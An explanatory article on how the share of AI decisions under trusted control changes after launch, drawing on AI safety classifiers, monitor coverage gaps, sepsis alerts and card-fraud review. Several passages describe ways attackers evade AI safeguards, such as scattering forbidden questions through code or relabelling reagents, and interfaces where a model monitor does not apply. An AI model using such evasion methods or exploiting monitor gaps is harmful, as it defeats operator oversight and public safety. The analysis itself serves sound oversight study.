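# How the share of AI decisions under trusted control changes after deployment

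## What counts as trusted control, and what makes its share move

Organisations that use an AI system rarely leave every decision to it. A *trusted control* is a person, rule or program that the operator relies on to make, check, block or redirect a decision. For example, a bank has a model score card payments, and investigators look into the suspicious ones. A hospital has software raise an alarm about a patient and leaves the treatment to doctors. A chatbot company runs a lightweight program over each request before its main model answers. A trusted control can also be a weaker AI model or a classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into categories (here usually harmful and harmless). "Trusted" means only that the operator relies on the control, not that anyone has proved it reliable, and some trusted controls work poorly.

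The share of decisions under trusted control changes after deployment. An operator measures it around launch, on one set of users and requests. Then new users make different requests, some try to get around the controls, and the operator changes its own settings. A promise such as "people check one decision in ten" can stop being true without anyone deciding to break it.

### One request, several shares

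Suppose a chemist asks Claude Fable, a highly capable model that the AI company Anthropic offers to the general public, for help designing a drug molecule. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Such a classifier usually produces a score, and the operator picks a *threshold* above which the classifier flags a case. Below the threshold, Fable answers as normal. Above it, the outcome depends on the topic and on a setting. With automatic switching on, a flagged chemistry request goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and the chemist sees a notice of the switch. Sending a flagged request to a less capable model than the one the user chose is a *fallback*. If the chemist has turned automatic switching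 off, the conversation pauses until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model by hand. An attempt to extract the model's reasoning is blocked, with no fallback. Other companies' systems might instead put the flagged case in a queue for a human reviewer.

The *screened share* is the fraction of decisions that a trusted control looks at, whatever it then does. For Fable it is 100%, since the classifiers run on every request. The *intervened share* is the fraction that a control blocks, redirects or escalates, which Anthropic put at under 5% of sessions when it launched Fable in June 2026. The *human-reviewed share* is the fraction that a person approves or checks, and for Fable it is presumably tiny. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers business customers whose conversations the company would otherwise not store, and says that by default no employee can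 read them. A small group of approved reviewers can get logged access, for instance after automated systems have flagged something. A company can therefore truthfully say that it checks every request even if people read almost none of them.

The choice of denominator matters here. A session with fifty requests and one fallback counts in full as a session with a fallback, even though the classifiers intervened on only 2% of its requests. The denominator also matters for the *automated share*, the fraction of decisions made without a person, which online platforms usually report for content removals. If a platform removes 100 posts, 97 of them without human involvement, its automated share of removals is 97%, but that figure excludes decisions to leave posts up.

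Screening can also have layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop people extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small classifier examines all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second classifier, roughly three times as large, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can be set to flag readily, because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing. The researchers set the second threshold so that the larger classifier, working alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a fixed collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran a later version alongside live traffic, without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Under the definition above, passing a case to the second classifier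 counts as an intervention, so a cascade like this intervenes in about a tenth of its traffic even though it refuses far less. It therefore makes sense to give a figure for each stage.

Even a screened share of 100% needs checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had deployed models with bioweapon classifiers from May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of flagged traffic that might have revealed the gap. Anthropic later ran one of its models over everything the contractors had typed, and the model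 flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and another 30, which is less than one transcript per million exchanges, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is fairly reassuring about the eleven months, although the search was only as reliable as the model that did it. It is less reassuring about the figure of 100%, because a screened share is calculated only from the traffic that the operator remembers to count. Anthropic itself concluded that other gaps of the same kind were more likely than it had thought.

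### What an operator can promise

An *oversight guarantee* is a stated level of control or error that the operator intends to maintain after launch. It can set the share of decisions that people will check, such as 5%. It can cap the share of harmful cases that get through at, say, one in ten. Or it can require review of every decision in a high-stakes class, such as payments above a certain sum or commands that delete files.

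A cap on missed harm requires a figure for *recall*, the fraction of harmful cases that a control flags. OpenAI reported that the monitoring system on its GPT-5.6 models had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, on test cases it had selected for difficulty. Because the test set is fixed, these figures can't establish recall after launch, when people adapt their attacks. In every round of testing on the same system, the UK AI Security Institute found "universal jailbreaks" for cybersecurity, which are attacks that work across many forbidden requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific vulnerabilities, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

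OpenAI's monitoring of its later model GPT-6 Astra comes fairly close to full review of one class of decisions. An automated monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is overstepping the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. But OpenAI does not apply the monitor to one of its programming interfaces because, OpenAI says, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the work. It also runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor steps in. A customer who moves work from one interface to another may change how that work is monitored without knowing it.

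Someone or something also has to decide which cases belong to the class. In OpenAI's separate system against misuse, a fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model judges whether to block it. Messages that the fast classifier misses never reach the slower model. If each stage caught 95% of the harmful cases that reached it, the pair would catch about 90%.

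A company can easily keep one of these guarantees while losing another. Suppose it makes a million decisions a day and people review 5% of them, or 50,000, including all 40,000 in a high-stakes class. If that class grows to 60,000 while the total stays the same, continuing to review exactly 5% leaves at least 10,000 high-stakes decisions unreviewed. Reviewing all 60,000 instead raises the share to 6% and, unless the company hires still more reviewers, leaves every other decision unreviewed. Neither choice determines how much harm gets through, since some of it may come from ordinary decisions.

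A limit on the share of harmful cases that get through does not limit their number. If harmful cases triple, the number getting through can triple too, while still being no more than one in ten. An operator who wants to limit the damage has to cap the count, or the count per million requests, and whether that cap holds depends on how many people attempt harm.

### The arithmetic of the intervened share

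Two more quantities are needed. The *base rate* is the fraction of all cases that are harmful. The *false positive rate* is the fraction of harmless cases that a control flags. Every flagged case is either harmful or harmless, so if each flag leads to an intervention,

intervened share = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Epidemiologists have long used the same identity for medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it from the law of total probability in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. They call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false positive rate "specificity".

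A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, with a base rate of 0.5%, recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The first row below shows the shares at launch. In the other rows, the base rate, the recall or both are different, but the false positive rate stays at 2%.

| | Harmful requests | Caught | Missed | Harmless but flagged | Intervened share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 19,900 | 2.44% |
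| Base rate triples to 1.5% | 15,000 | 13,500 | 1,500 | 19,700 | 3.32% |
| Adversaries cut recall to 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 19,900 | 2.24% |
| Base rate doubles and recall halves | 10,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 19,800 | 2.43% |

More than four in five of the requests flagged at launch are harmless, which is normal when harm is rare. Tripling the harm raises the intervened share enough for an attentive operator to notice. When adversaries learn to get past the classifier, missed harmful requests rise from 500 to 2,500 a day, but the share falls by only a fifth of a percentage point, which looks like an improvement. In the last row, eleven times as much harm gets through as at launch, yet the share differs by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

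When the base rate is low, the intervened share mostly reflects the classifier's false alarms, because the identity multiplies recall by the base rate and the false positive rate by one minus the base rate. At a base rate of 0.5%, a ten-point fall in recall lowers the share by 0.05 points, while a one-point rise in the false positive rate raises it by almost a full point.

One can also run the identity backwards, which is what the Rogan-Gladen estimator does:

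base rate = (intervened share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This works if the operator knows the current recall and false positive rate. Suppose the operator in the third row sees 2.24% and still believes recall is 90%. The formula returns a base rate of 0.27%, and the operator concludes that harmful requests have nearly halved, when in fact the attackers have got better.

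Uncertainty about the error rates is also a problem. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African health study tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV. A company that has checked its classifier by hand on a few dozen harmless requests would face much the same uncertainty.

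Raw counts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million, more than sixteen times as many. More users, more abuse, a lower threshold for bans or a new detection method could each explain the increase. Appeals provide slightly more evidence. Anthropic overturned about 3% of appealed bans in the earlier period (1,000 of 35,000) and nearly 11% in the later one (42,000 of 398,000). The rise suggests that a larger proportion of bans were mistaken, but it could also reflect a change in who appeals or in how leniently Anthropic judges appeals.

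### Mix effects and rate effects

The share of decisions under trusted control can change even if the controls treat each group of users as before, because the mix of users can change. Suppose a service has people review 80% of what new users do and 60% of what experienced users do. If both groups are equally active, people review 70% of all activity. If new users come to make up 75% of the activity, that figure rises to 75%.

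This is a *mix effect*: a change in the overall share caused by a change in who uses the system or for what, with each group's own rate unchanged. A *rate effect* is a change in the overall share caused by changed rates within the groups. The standard way to separate them comes from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, whose technique, as *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* recounts, went by the name "components of a difference between two rates". Summed over all groups,

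change in share = (change in group's weight × group's average rate) + (group's average weight × change in group's rate)

where a group's weight is its part of the total activity, and the averages are over the before and after values. In the example the first term is 0.25 × 80% − 0.25 × 60%, or 5 points, and the second is zero. Taking averages is a choice. Kitagawa also had a version that keeps the old weights and rates and reports the leftover, where both changed at once, as a separate interaction term. Averaging splits that leftover evenly between mix and rate.

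Demographers mostly apply the method to births and deaths. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021*, for example, uses it to estimate how much a country's stillbirth rate would differ if only the mothers' ages or the number of twin births had been different. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* notes that the method applies to any quantity that can be written as group shares times group-specific values, and a review rate can be written this way.

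The split is most useful when the total does not change. If the service above shifts to 75% new users, and reviewers who are short of time cut review by five points in each group, to 75% for new users and 55% for the rest, the total stays at 70%. The mix effect is plus five points and the rate effect is minus five. A fixed-share guarantee of 70% would still hold, even though users in both groups get less review than before.

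The intervened-share identity is a case of this split, with harmful and harmless requests as the two groups and recall and the false positive rate as their rates. Tripling the base rate is a pure mix effect, and the attackers who halve recall produce a pure rate effect. An operator can usually tell new users from old ones, but it has no list of which requests were harmful, so it must guess at the split between harmful and harmless requests, which is the one it cares about most.

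The division between mix and rate can also depend on how the traffic is grouped. If new users shift towards riskier tasks, the change appears as a rate effect when traffic is grouped by experience and as a mix effect when it is grouped by type of task. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease*, which uses the same method, warns that the split is arithmetic and does not by itself identify any mechanism. A rate effect of minus five points could come from tired reviewers, a new threshold or a staff cut.

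### What changes after launch

The users can change, as when COVID-19 patients filled hospitals whose sepsis alarms had been developed on other patients. Existing users can also start asking for different things. Both kinds of change alter the groups' weights, and often the base rate too.

Adversaries try to lower recall. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question through computer code and had the model reassemble them, and others who got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answers. Such tricks can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of this general type lowered a model's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody will find an attack that reduces performance less.

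*Review capacity*, the number of cases that people can examine in a given time, directly affects the human-reviewed share. Facebook and YouTube lost review capacity in 2020, when they sent human reviewers home. Capacity can also fall short without any loss of staff. Suppose the service in the table sends every flagged request to a person, and its staff can handle 25,000 a day. At launch that is just enough. After the base rate triples, 33,200 flagged requests arrive each day, and the operator has to leave 8,200 unread or raise the threshold until staff can handle the queue. Raising the threshold lowers recall. A change in the outside world has then weakened the control because staffing is limited. Any card-fraud team with a fixed number of investigators faces this problem constantly.

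Operators also change thresholds for their own reasons, such as annoying fewer customers or saving money. Users control some of the settings too. The chemist who turned off automatic switching got a pause instead of the fallback other users get, and people who work with coding agents largely decide how many of the agent's actions they approve by hand.

Statisticians have names for three kinds of change in the cases themselves. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs while the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same, as *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines it. *Base-rate shift*, also called prior probability shift, label shift or prevalence shift, is a change in the proportions of harmful and harmless cases while each kind looks the same as before. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between input and correct label, so that the same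 input now deserves a different label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that a doctor might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia after it. Researchers who work on data streams commonly use "concept drift" loosely for all three, according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020).

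The distinctions matter because each change affects the identity differently. Under base-rate shift, harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before, so recall and the false positive rate stay the same and only the base rate changes. Covariate shift can change all three. The two may be impossible to tell apart in practice. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot determine which has occurred.

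Pure concept drift is worse because the intervened share does not move at all, however far recall has fallen. The inputs keep their old distribution and only the correct labels change, so a fixed classifier goes on producing the same scores in the same proportions. The operator can detect the drop only from labels, which arrive after a *label delay*, the time between a decision and learning whether it was right. A cardholder may need weeks to spot a fraudulent payment, and the label may never come for a harmful request that a chatbot answered. With the numbers in the table and a label delay of thirty days, an operator whose recall had dropped to 50% would let through 75,000 harmful requests, instead of the expected 15,000, before the first of their labels arrived.

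## Hospital sepsis alerts when the patients changed in 2020

In March and April 2020, the patients in American hospitals changed within a few weeks, while the program many hospitals used to watch for sepsis stayed the same. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients do better the sooner they get fluids and antibiotics. The program was the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health record company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes it computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the physician Karandeep Singh describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set its alert threshold at 6. When a score triggers an alert, a nurse or doctor has to reassess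 the patient and decide whether to order tests or start treatment. So the screened share is close to 100%, and the intervened share is the fraction of patients who trigger an alert.

### Fewer patients, more alerts

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 3, 2019 to April 25, 2020. COVID-19 reached the hospitals at different times, so the researchers lined up the data on the week of each hospital's first case. They used a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. These are their daily figures for all 24 hospitals together:

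| Week beginning, relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The researchers mainly compared the three weeks before the first case with the three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, the number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. That share had stayed close to 9% for the two months before the first case. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, while smaller ones varied more.

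The share rose partly because there were fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and people who come in for a planned operation are mostly not very ill. In the first week after the first case, the number of alerts fell slightly, but the share still rose because the beds were emptying. Even if none of the patients who disappeared between the first and fifth rows would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of only 14%. Reaching 21% took at least 410 additional alerts a day, which must have come from patients who were sicker, or ill in a different way, than those before.

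### More sepsis or more false alarms

Either could raise the intervened share, which includes both the septic patients the model correctly flags and the patients it flags by mistake. Determining which group grew requires the model's error rates, but Wong and colleagues did not evaluate its accuracy.

Error rates from before the pandemic exist for one of the hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, with the same threshold of 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. Its recall was therefore 33%, its false positive rate 17% and its intervened share 18%. Epic disputed the study, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity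 of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributed the disagreement to definitions, since Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes.

At those rates, more sepsis alone could not have doubled the share of patients flagged. Even if every patient had had sepsis, the model would have flagged 33% of them, which is 1.8 times the usual 18%, but the share in the 24 hospitals rose by a factor of 2.2. The comparison is rough because the validation counted whole hospitalizations and the later study counted patients per day. Still, recall, the false positive rate or both very likely rose too, which is plausible because very ill patients have more abnormal readings, with or without sepsis.

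That leaves a wide range of possibilities, as two invented examples show. Suppose that by late April 20% of patients had sepsis, and the model caught 60% of them and flagged 10.6% of the rest. The share of patients flagged would be 20.5%, and most alerts would be correct. Now suppose that 7% had sepsis, and the model still caught 33% of them but flagged 19.6% of the rest. The share would again be 20.5%, but only one alert in nine would be correct. The alert counts fit both examples equally well.

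Some outside evidence suggests that true sepsis did increase. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022 and found sepsis caused by the coronavirus in 28.2% of the patients who tested positive for the virus. In the first months, about a third of the patients with this kind of sepsis died. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been for patients who did have sepsis. But it was viral sepsis, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had built many of their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection. Whether an alert about such a patient counts as correct depends on whether alerts are judged by if the patient has sepsis or by if the patient needs the treatment the alert is meant to prompt.

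### Michigan turns the alerts off

The University of Michigan's hospital stopped the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that there were too many, at levels that Singh said "felt untenable". Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, that the hospital's committee for governing clinical AI made the decision, and that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A high temperature that would have suggested a bacterial infection in January could easily mean COVID-19 in April. This is concept drift, as described in the previous section, and it occurred in addition to the change in the hospital's patients.

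The letter calls the alerts "spurious", a stronger claim than the 24-hospital study supports, even though Singh, who chaired the committee, is an author of both. The claim is best read as the judgement of clinicians who were there, which deserves weight but isn't a measurement of the false positive rate.

The pause took the model's intervened share at Michigan to zero, leaving staff to spot sepsis without it. Of the 843 septic patients whom the model caught in the pre-pandemic validation, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. That is about four a week, out of roughly 150 flagged hospitalizations. In ordinary times, switching off the model would therefore have removed a useful warning for at most a few patients each week, and the warning would not have helped all of them. The figure for April 2020 could have been higher or lower. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency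 Departments*, a review of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced sepsis alerts, which suggests that such alerts can help. But it can't show what this particular model did for patients already on the wards.

The hospital had resumed alerts from the first version of the model by the time it moved to the second version in November 2024.

### The cost of alerts when staff numbers are fixed

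The average hospital in the study went from about 40 alerts a day to 57. If staff could follow up only 40 and could not tell which alerts mattered, they would have left 30% of them unchecked, including some for septic patients. Assuming recall stayed at its pre-pandemic 33%, the share of septic patients who were both flagged and checked would have fallen to 23%, even though the model had not changed. Hospitals had fewer patients in April 2020, but those patients needed much more care. More than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients admitted in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

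Staff may also respond less to each alert as the number of alerts grows, which is usually called *alert fatigue*. The 24-hospital study did not measure this, but Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured it in primary care in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed about 1.27 million automatic reminders, for things like vaccinations and diabetes tests, sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City over three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder fell by 30%. Clinicians who got more reminders per visit than the median accepted 16% of them, while the others accepted 27%. The likelihood of acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the proportion of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same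 patient.

The number of reminders per patient mattered, and so did how often they repeated something the clinician already knew. Both factors are worrying for a sepsis model in a pandemic, because alerts per patient more than doubled and a feverish patient who stays for a week can set off an alert every day. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians did not gradually tire of a new reminder over the following months. However, the study compared clinicians with one another and did not follow anyone through a surge. Ignoring a flu vaccine reminder is also much less serious than ignoring a sepsis alert, so the 30% figure shouldn't be applied to hospital wards. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes alert fatigue as still poorly understood and inconsistently measured.

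At Yale New Haven Health, the Epic model fired more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of them. These figures come from AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), and AgileMD sells the rival tool that Yale adopted afterwards. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, blames alert fatigue and the burden on staff as much as the model. The 13% figure alone can't show whether that is right, and some staff may have checked on the patient without clicking on the alert.

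### The second version

All of this concerns the first version of Epic's model. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune with data from their own past patients. As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organizations still used the first.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan. It did better than the first version in all four, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no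 better than chance. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

The threshold needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The published error rates imply that the model would flag about 19% of visits at Michigan and about 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with the same recall at both. Most of the gap comes from the false positive rate, which was 17% at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth, though sepsis was also more common at Michigan. The researchers suggest that complicated patients in specialist hospitals are harder for the model to judge. The kind of difference that appeared within a few weeks in 2020 also exists permanently between hospitals, so a hospital that copies a neighbour's threshold may get a very different number of alerts.

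To reduce the number of alerts, Wong and Currey's team recommend muting repeat alerts about the same patient for some hours, but this can also make the alerts less accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, with the scores hidden from staff. There were six false alerts for every true one when only each patient's highest score was counted, and 24 when every score during the stay was counted, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, which is hardly better than chance. The likely reason is that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and muting then hides the later alert that would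 have been correct. Muting does reduce the number of alerts, so a hospital that tracked only its intervened share would think it had solved the problem.

### Noticing the next change

At Michigan, nurses noticed the change in 2020. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested whether software could detect such a change, using records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death rather than sepsis. Their monitor compares the model's recent outputs with its outputs on earlier patients. It doesn't require data on who later died, so it avoids the label delay. The monitor detected a shift in April 2020 when it was run over past data in 14-day windows. The shift did not show up when the researchers treated the pandemic months as one block, so a hospital that checked only a long-run average could have missed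 it. Updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic.

A monitor of this kind can detect that a hospital's patients look different, but to learn whether the alerts have become less accurate, the hospital has to compare them with outcomes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did so week by week for a locally trained second version at Mass General Brigham and found no drift between March and August 2024. That is mildly encouraging, though nothing like the spring of 2020 happened in those months. The comparison also had an advantage that a working system lacks, because staff never saw the scores and so could not act on them.

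Once staff do act on alerts, patient outcomes become a misleading measure of the model's accuracy. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured recall was off by about 40% and the measured proportion of correct alerts by about 65%. A hospital could therefore switch off a model because its alerts were preventing sepsis. Their proposed correction requires a good estimate of how much treatment reduces the risk. So far it handles only models that make a single prediction per patient, whereas Epic's makes a new one every 15 minutes.

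## Card fraud detection with a fixed number of investigators

Card fraudsters, unlike patients monitored by a sepsis alarm, try to avoid detection, and they change tactics when a control starts to catch them. A card company may not learn for weeks or months that a payment was fraudulent, so it can be slow to notice that fraudsters have found a way around its controls. Even once it notices, it can't simply check more payments, because it has a limited number of investigators.

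European rules now require stronger proof of a payer's identity. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (2025) jointly report that this proof remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, but that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into making the payments themselves.

### From payment to verdict

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe the stages of a working system, modelled on the one their industrial partner uses every day:

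1. The payment terminal, or the card issuer's server for an online purchase, checks such things as the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. This takes a few milliseconds.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent. A rule might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. Investigators write these rules by hand and try to make sure that they rarely stop a genuine customer.
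3. Once a payment has gone through, software compares it with the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the location of the last purchase, and gives it a score. Some scores come from handwritten rules, for example 0.95 for a payment made within an hour of one on another continent. Others come from a model trained on past payments.
4. Investigators receive the highest-scoring payments as alerts. They phone the cardholder, record a verdict of "fraudulent" or "genuine", and block the card if it has been misused.
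5. Cardholders dispute other payments that they don't recognise, sometimes weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the company treats it as genuine.

The automatic stages give a screened share of 100%, while the human-reviewed share is well under 1%.

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long a company took to block defrauded cards. The real-time stage of its detection system has about a tenth of a second to decide and is designed to avoid blocking genuine payments, so much of the fraud is left to be detected later. The company had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and it blocked most of the rest within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further payment within a day of the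 first fraud.

Online shops often wait longer to learn which transactions were fraudulent. Mao, Liu and colleagues write in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) that a shop with its own reviewers gets their verdicts within minutes or hours. A chargeback, which is a bank's demand for the money back after a customer's complaint, can take weeks or months to arrive. People who monitor fraud models call the time before these labels arrive the *blind period*, because the company cannot yet measure how well its model works.

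### A fixed list in a growing stream of payments

Suppose investigators can check 100 alerts a day. That is 0.1% of 100,000 payments but only 0.05% of 200,000, so the human-reviewed share halves when business doubles, without any change of policy. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent at first, and each alert concerns a single payment, the list also limits how much fraud investigators can find:

| | Payments per day | Frauds per day | Human-reviewed share | Highest possible recall of the list |
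|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100,000 | 200 | 0.10% | 50% |
| Payments and frauds double | 200,000 | 400 | 0.05% | 25% |
| Only frauds double | 100,000 | 400 | 0.10% | 25% |

In the last row, the company still keeps a promise to review 0.1% of payments, but the list can now catch at most a quarter of the fraud. The middle row is probably more common. According to the European Banking Authority, fraud in the European Economic Area stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024, but its total value rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion. An anti-fraud team that did not grow would have had a fifth more fraud by value to deal with.

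With a fixed daily list, the score of the hundredth-riskiest payment becomes the cut-off, so the cut-off changes every day. On a busy day it rises, and investigators skip payments that they would have checked on a quiet one. (Real systems send out alerts during the day instead of ranking all the payments at the end, so the daily list is a simplification.) A higher cut-off can give investigators much better alerts, but it leaves more fraud unchecked. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, scored 2.4 million cards over 15 days. About 23% of the cards with scores above 0.95 were fraudulent, compared with 62% of those above 0.99.

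### Alert precision and the fraud outside the list

*Alert precision* is the fraction of alerts that are fraud. Investigators care about it because every false alarm means calling a customer who has no problem. If there are too many, investigators may start ignoring alerts, as hospital staff do. Precision is also one of the few things a fraud team can measure quickly, since the verdicts arrive within days.

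It tells the company nothing about fraud outside the list. To get from precision to recall, one needs the total number of frauds:

recall of the list = alert precision × number of alerts / number of frauds

Suppose that investigators check 100 alerts a day and find 50 frauds on a day with 200. Some months later, they find 80 on a day with 600. Precision has risen from 50% to 80%, but recall has fallen from 25% to 13%, and the number of frauds outside the alerts has risen from 150 to 520. A rise in precision may therefore mean only that there is more fraud. In the data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used for their 2018 paper, precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most defrauded cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest.

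The 2018 paper also proposes a corrected measure, which divides the number of defrauded cards found by the largest number that investigators could have found. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 defrauded ones, plain precision is 40% but the corrected figure is 80%. The company can calculate it only after the late labels arrive, so it is much more useful for comparing systems on old data than for running one.

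### Two kinds of label

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) assumed that investigators check 100 alerts a day and that the labels for all other payments arrive after seven days. Most earlier research on card fraud had assumed that a company learns the correct label of every payment by the next day. They had two sets of payments by European cardholders, one of 21.8 million from September 2013 to January 2014 and one of 7.6 million from 2014. The earlier set had about 160,000 payments and 304 frauds a day.

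A model retrained each night then has two kinds of label to learn from. Investigators' *feedback* is recent but scarce, with only 700 verdicts from the past week. *Delayed labels* cover every payment, but they are at least a week old. The researchers used 16 days of them, or about 2.6 million payments. The usual method would be to pool everything and train one classifier. They instead trained one classifier on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, and averaged the two scores. This is the resulting alert precision:

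| Training method | 2013–14 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both kinds pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Feedback only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Separate classifiers, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

In the earlier data, separate classifiers found about 13 more frauds a day than the pooled one, without any extra phone calls. They still found only about 70 of the 304 frauds, a recall of 23%.

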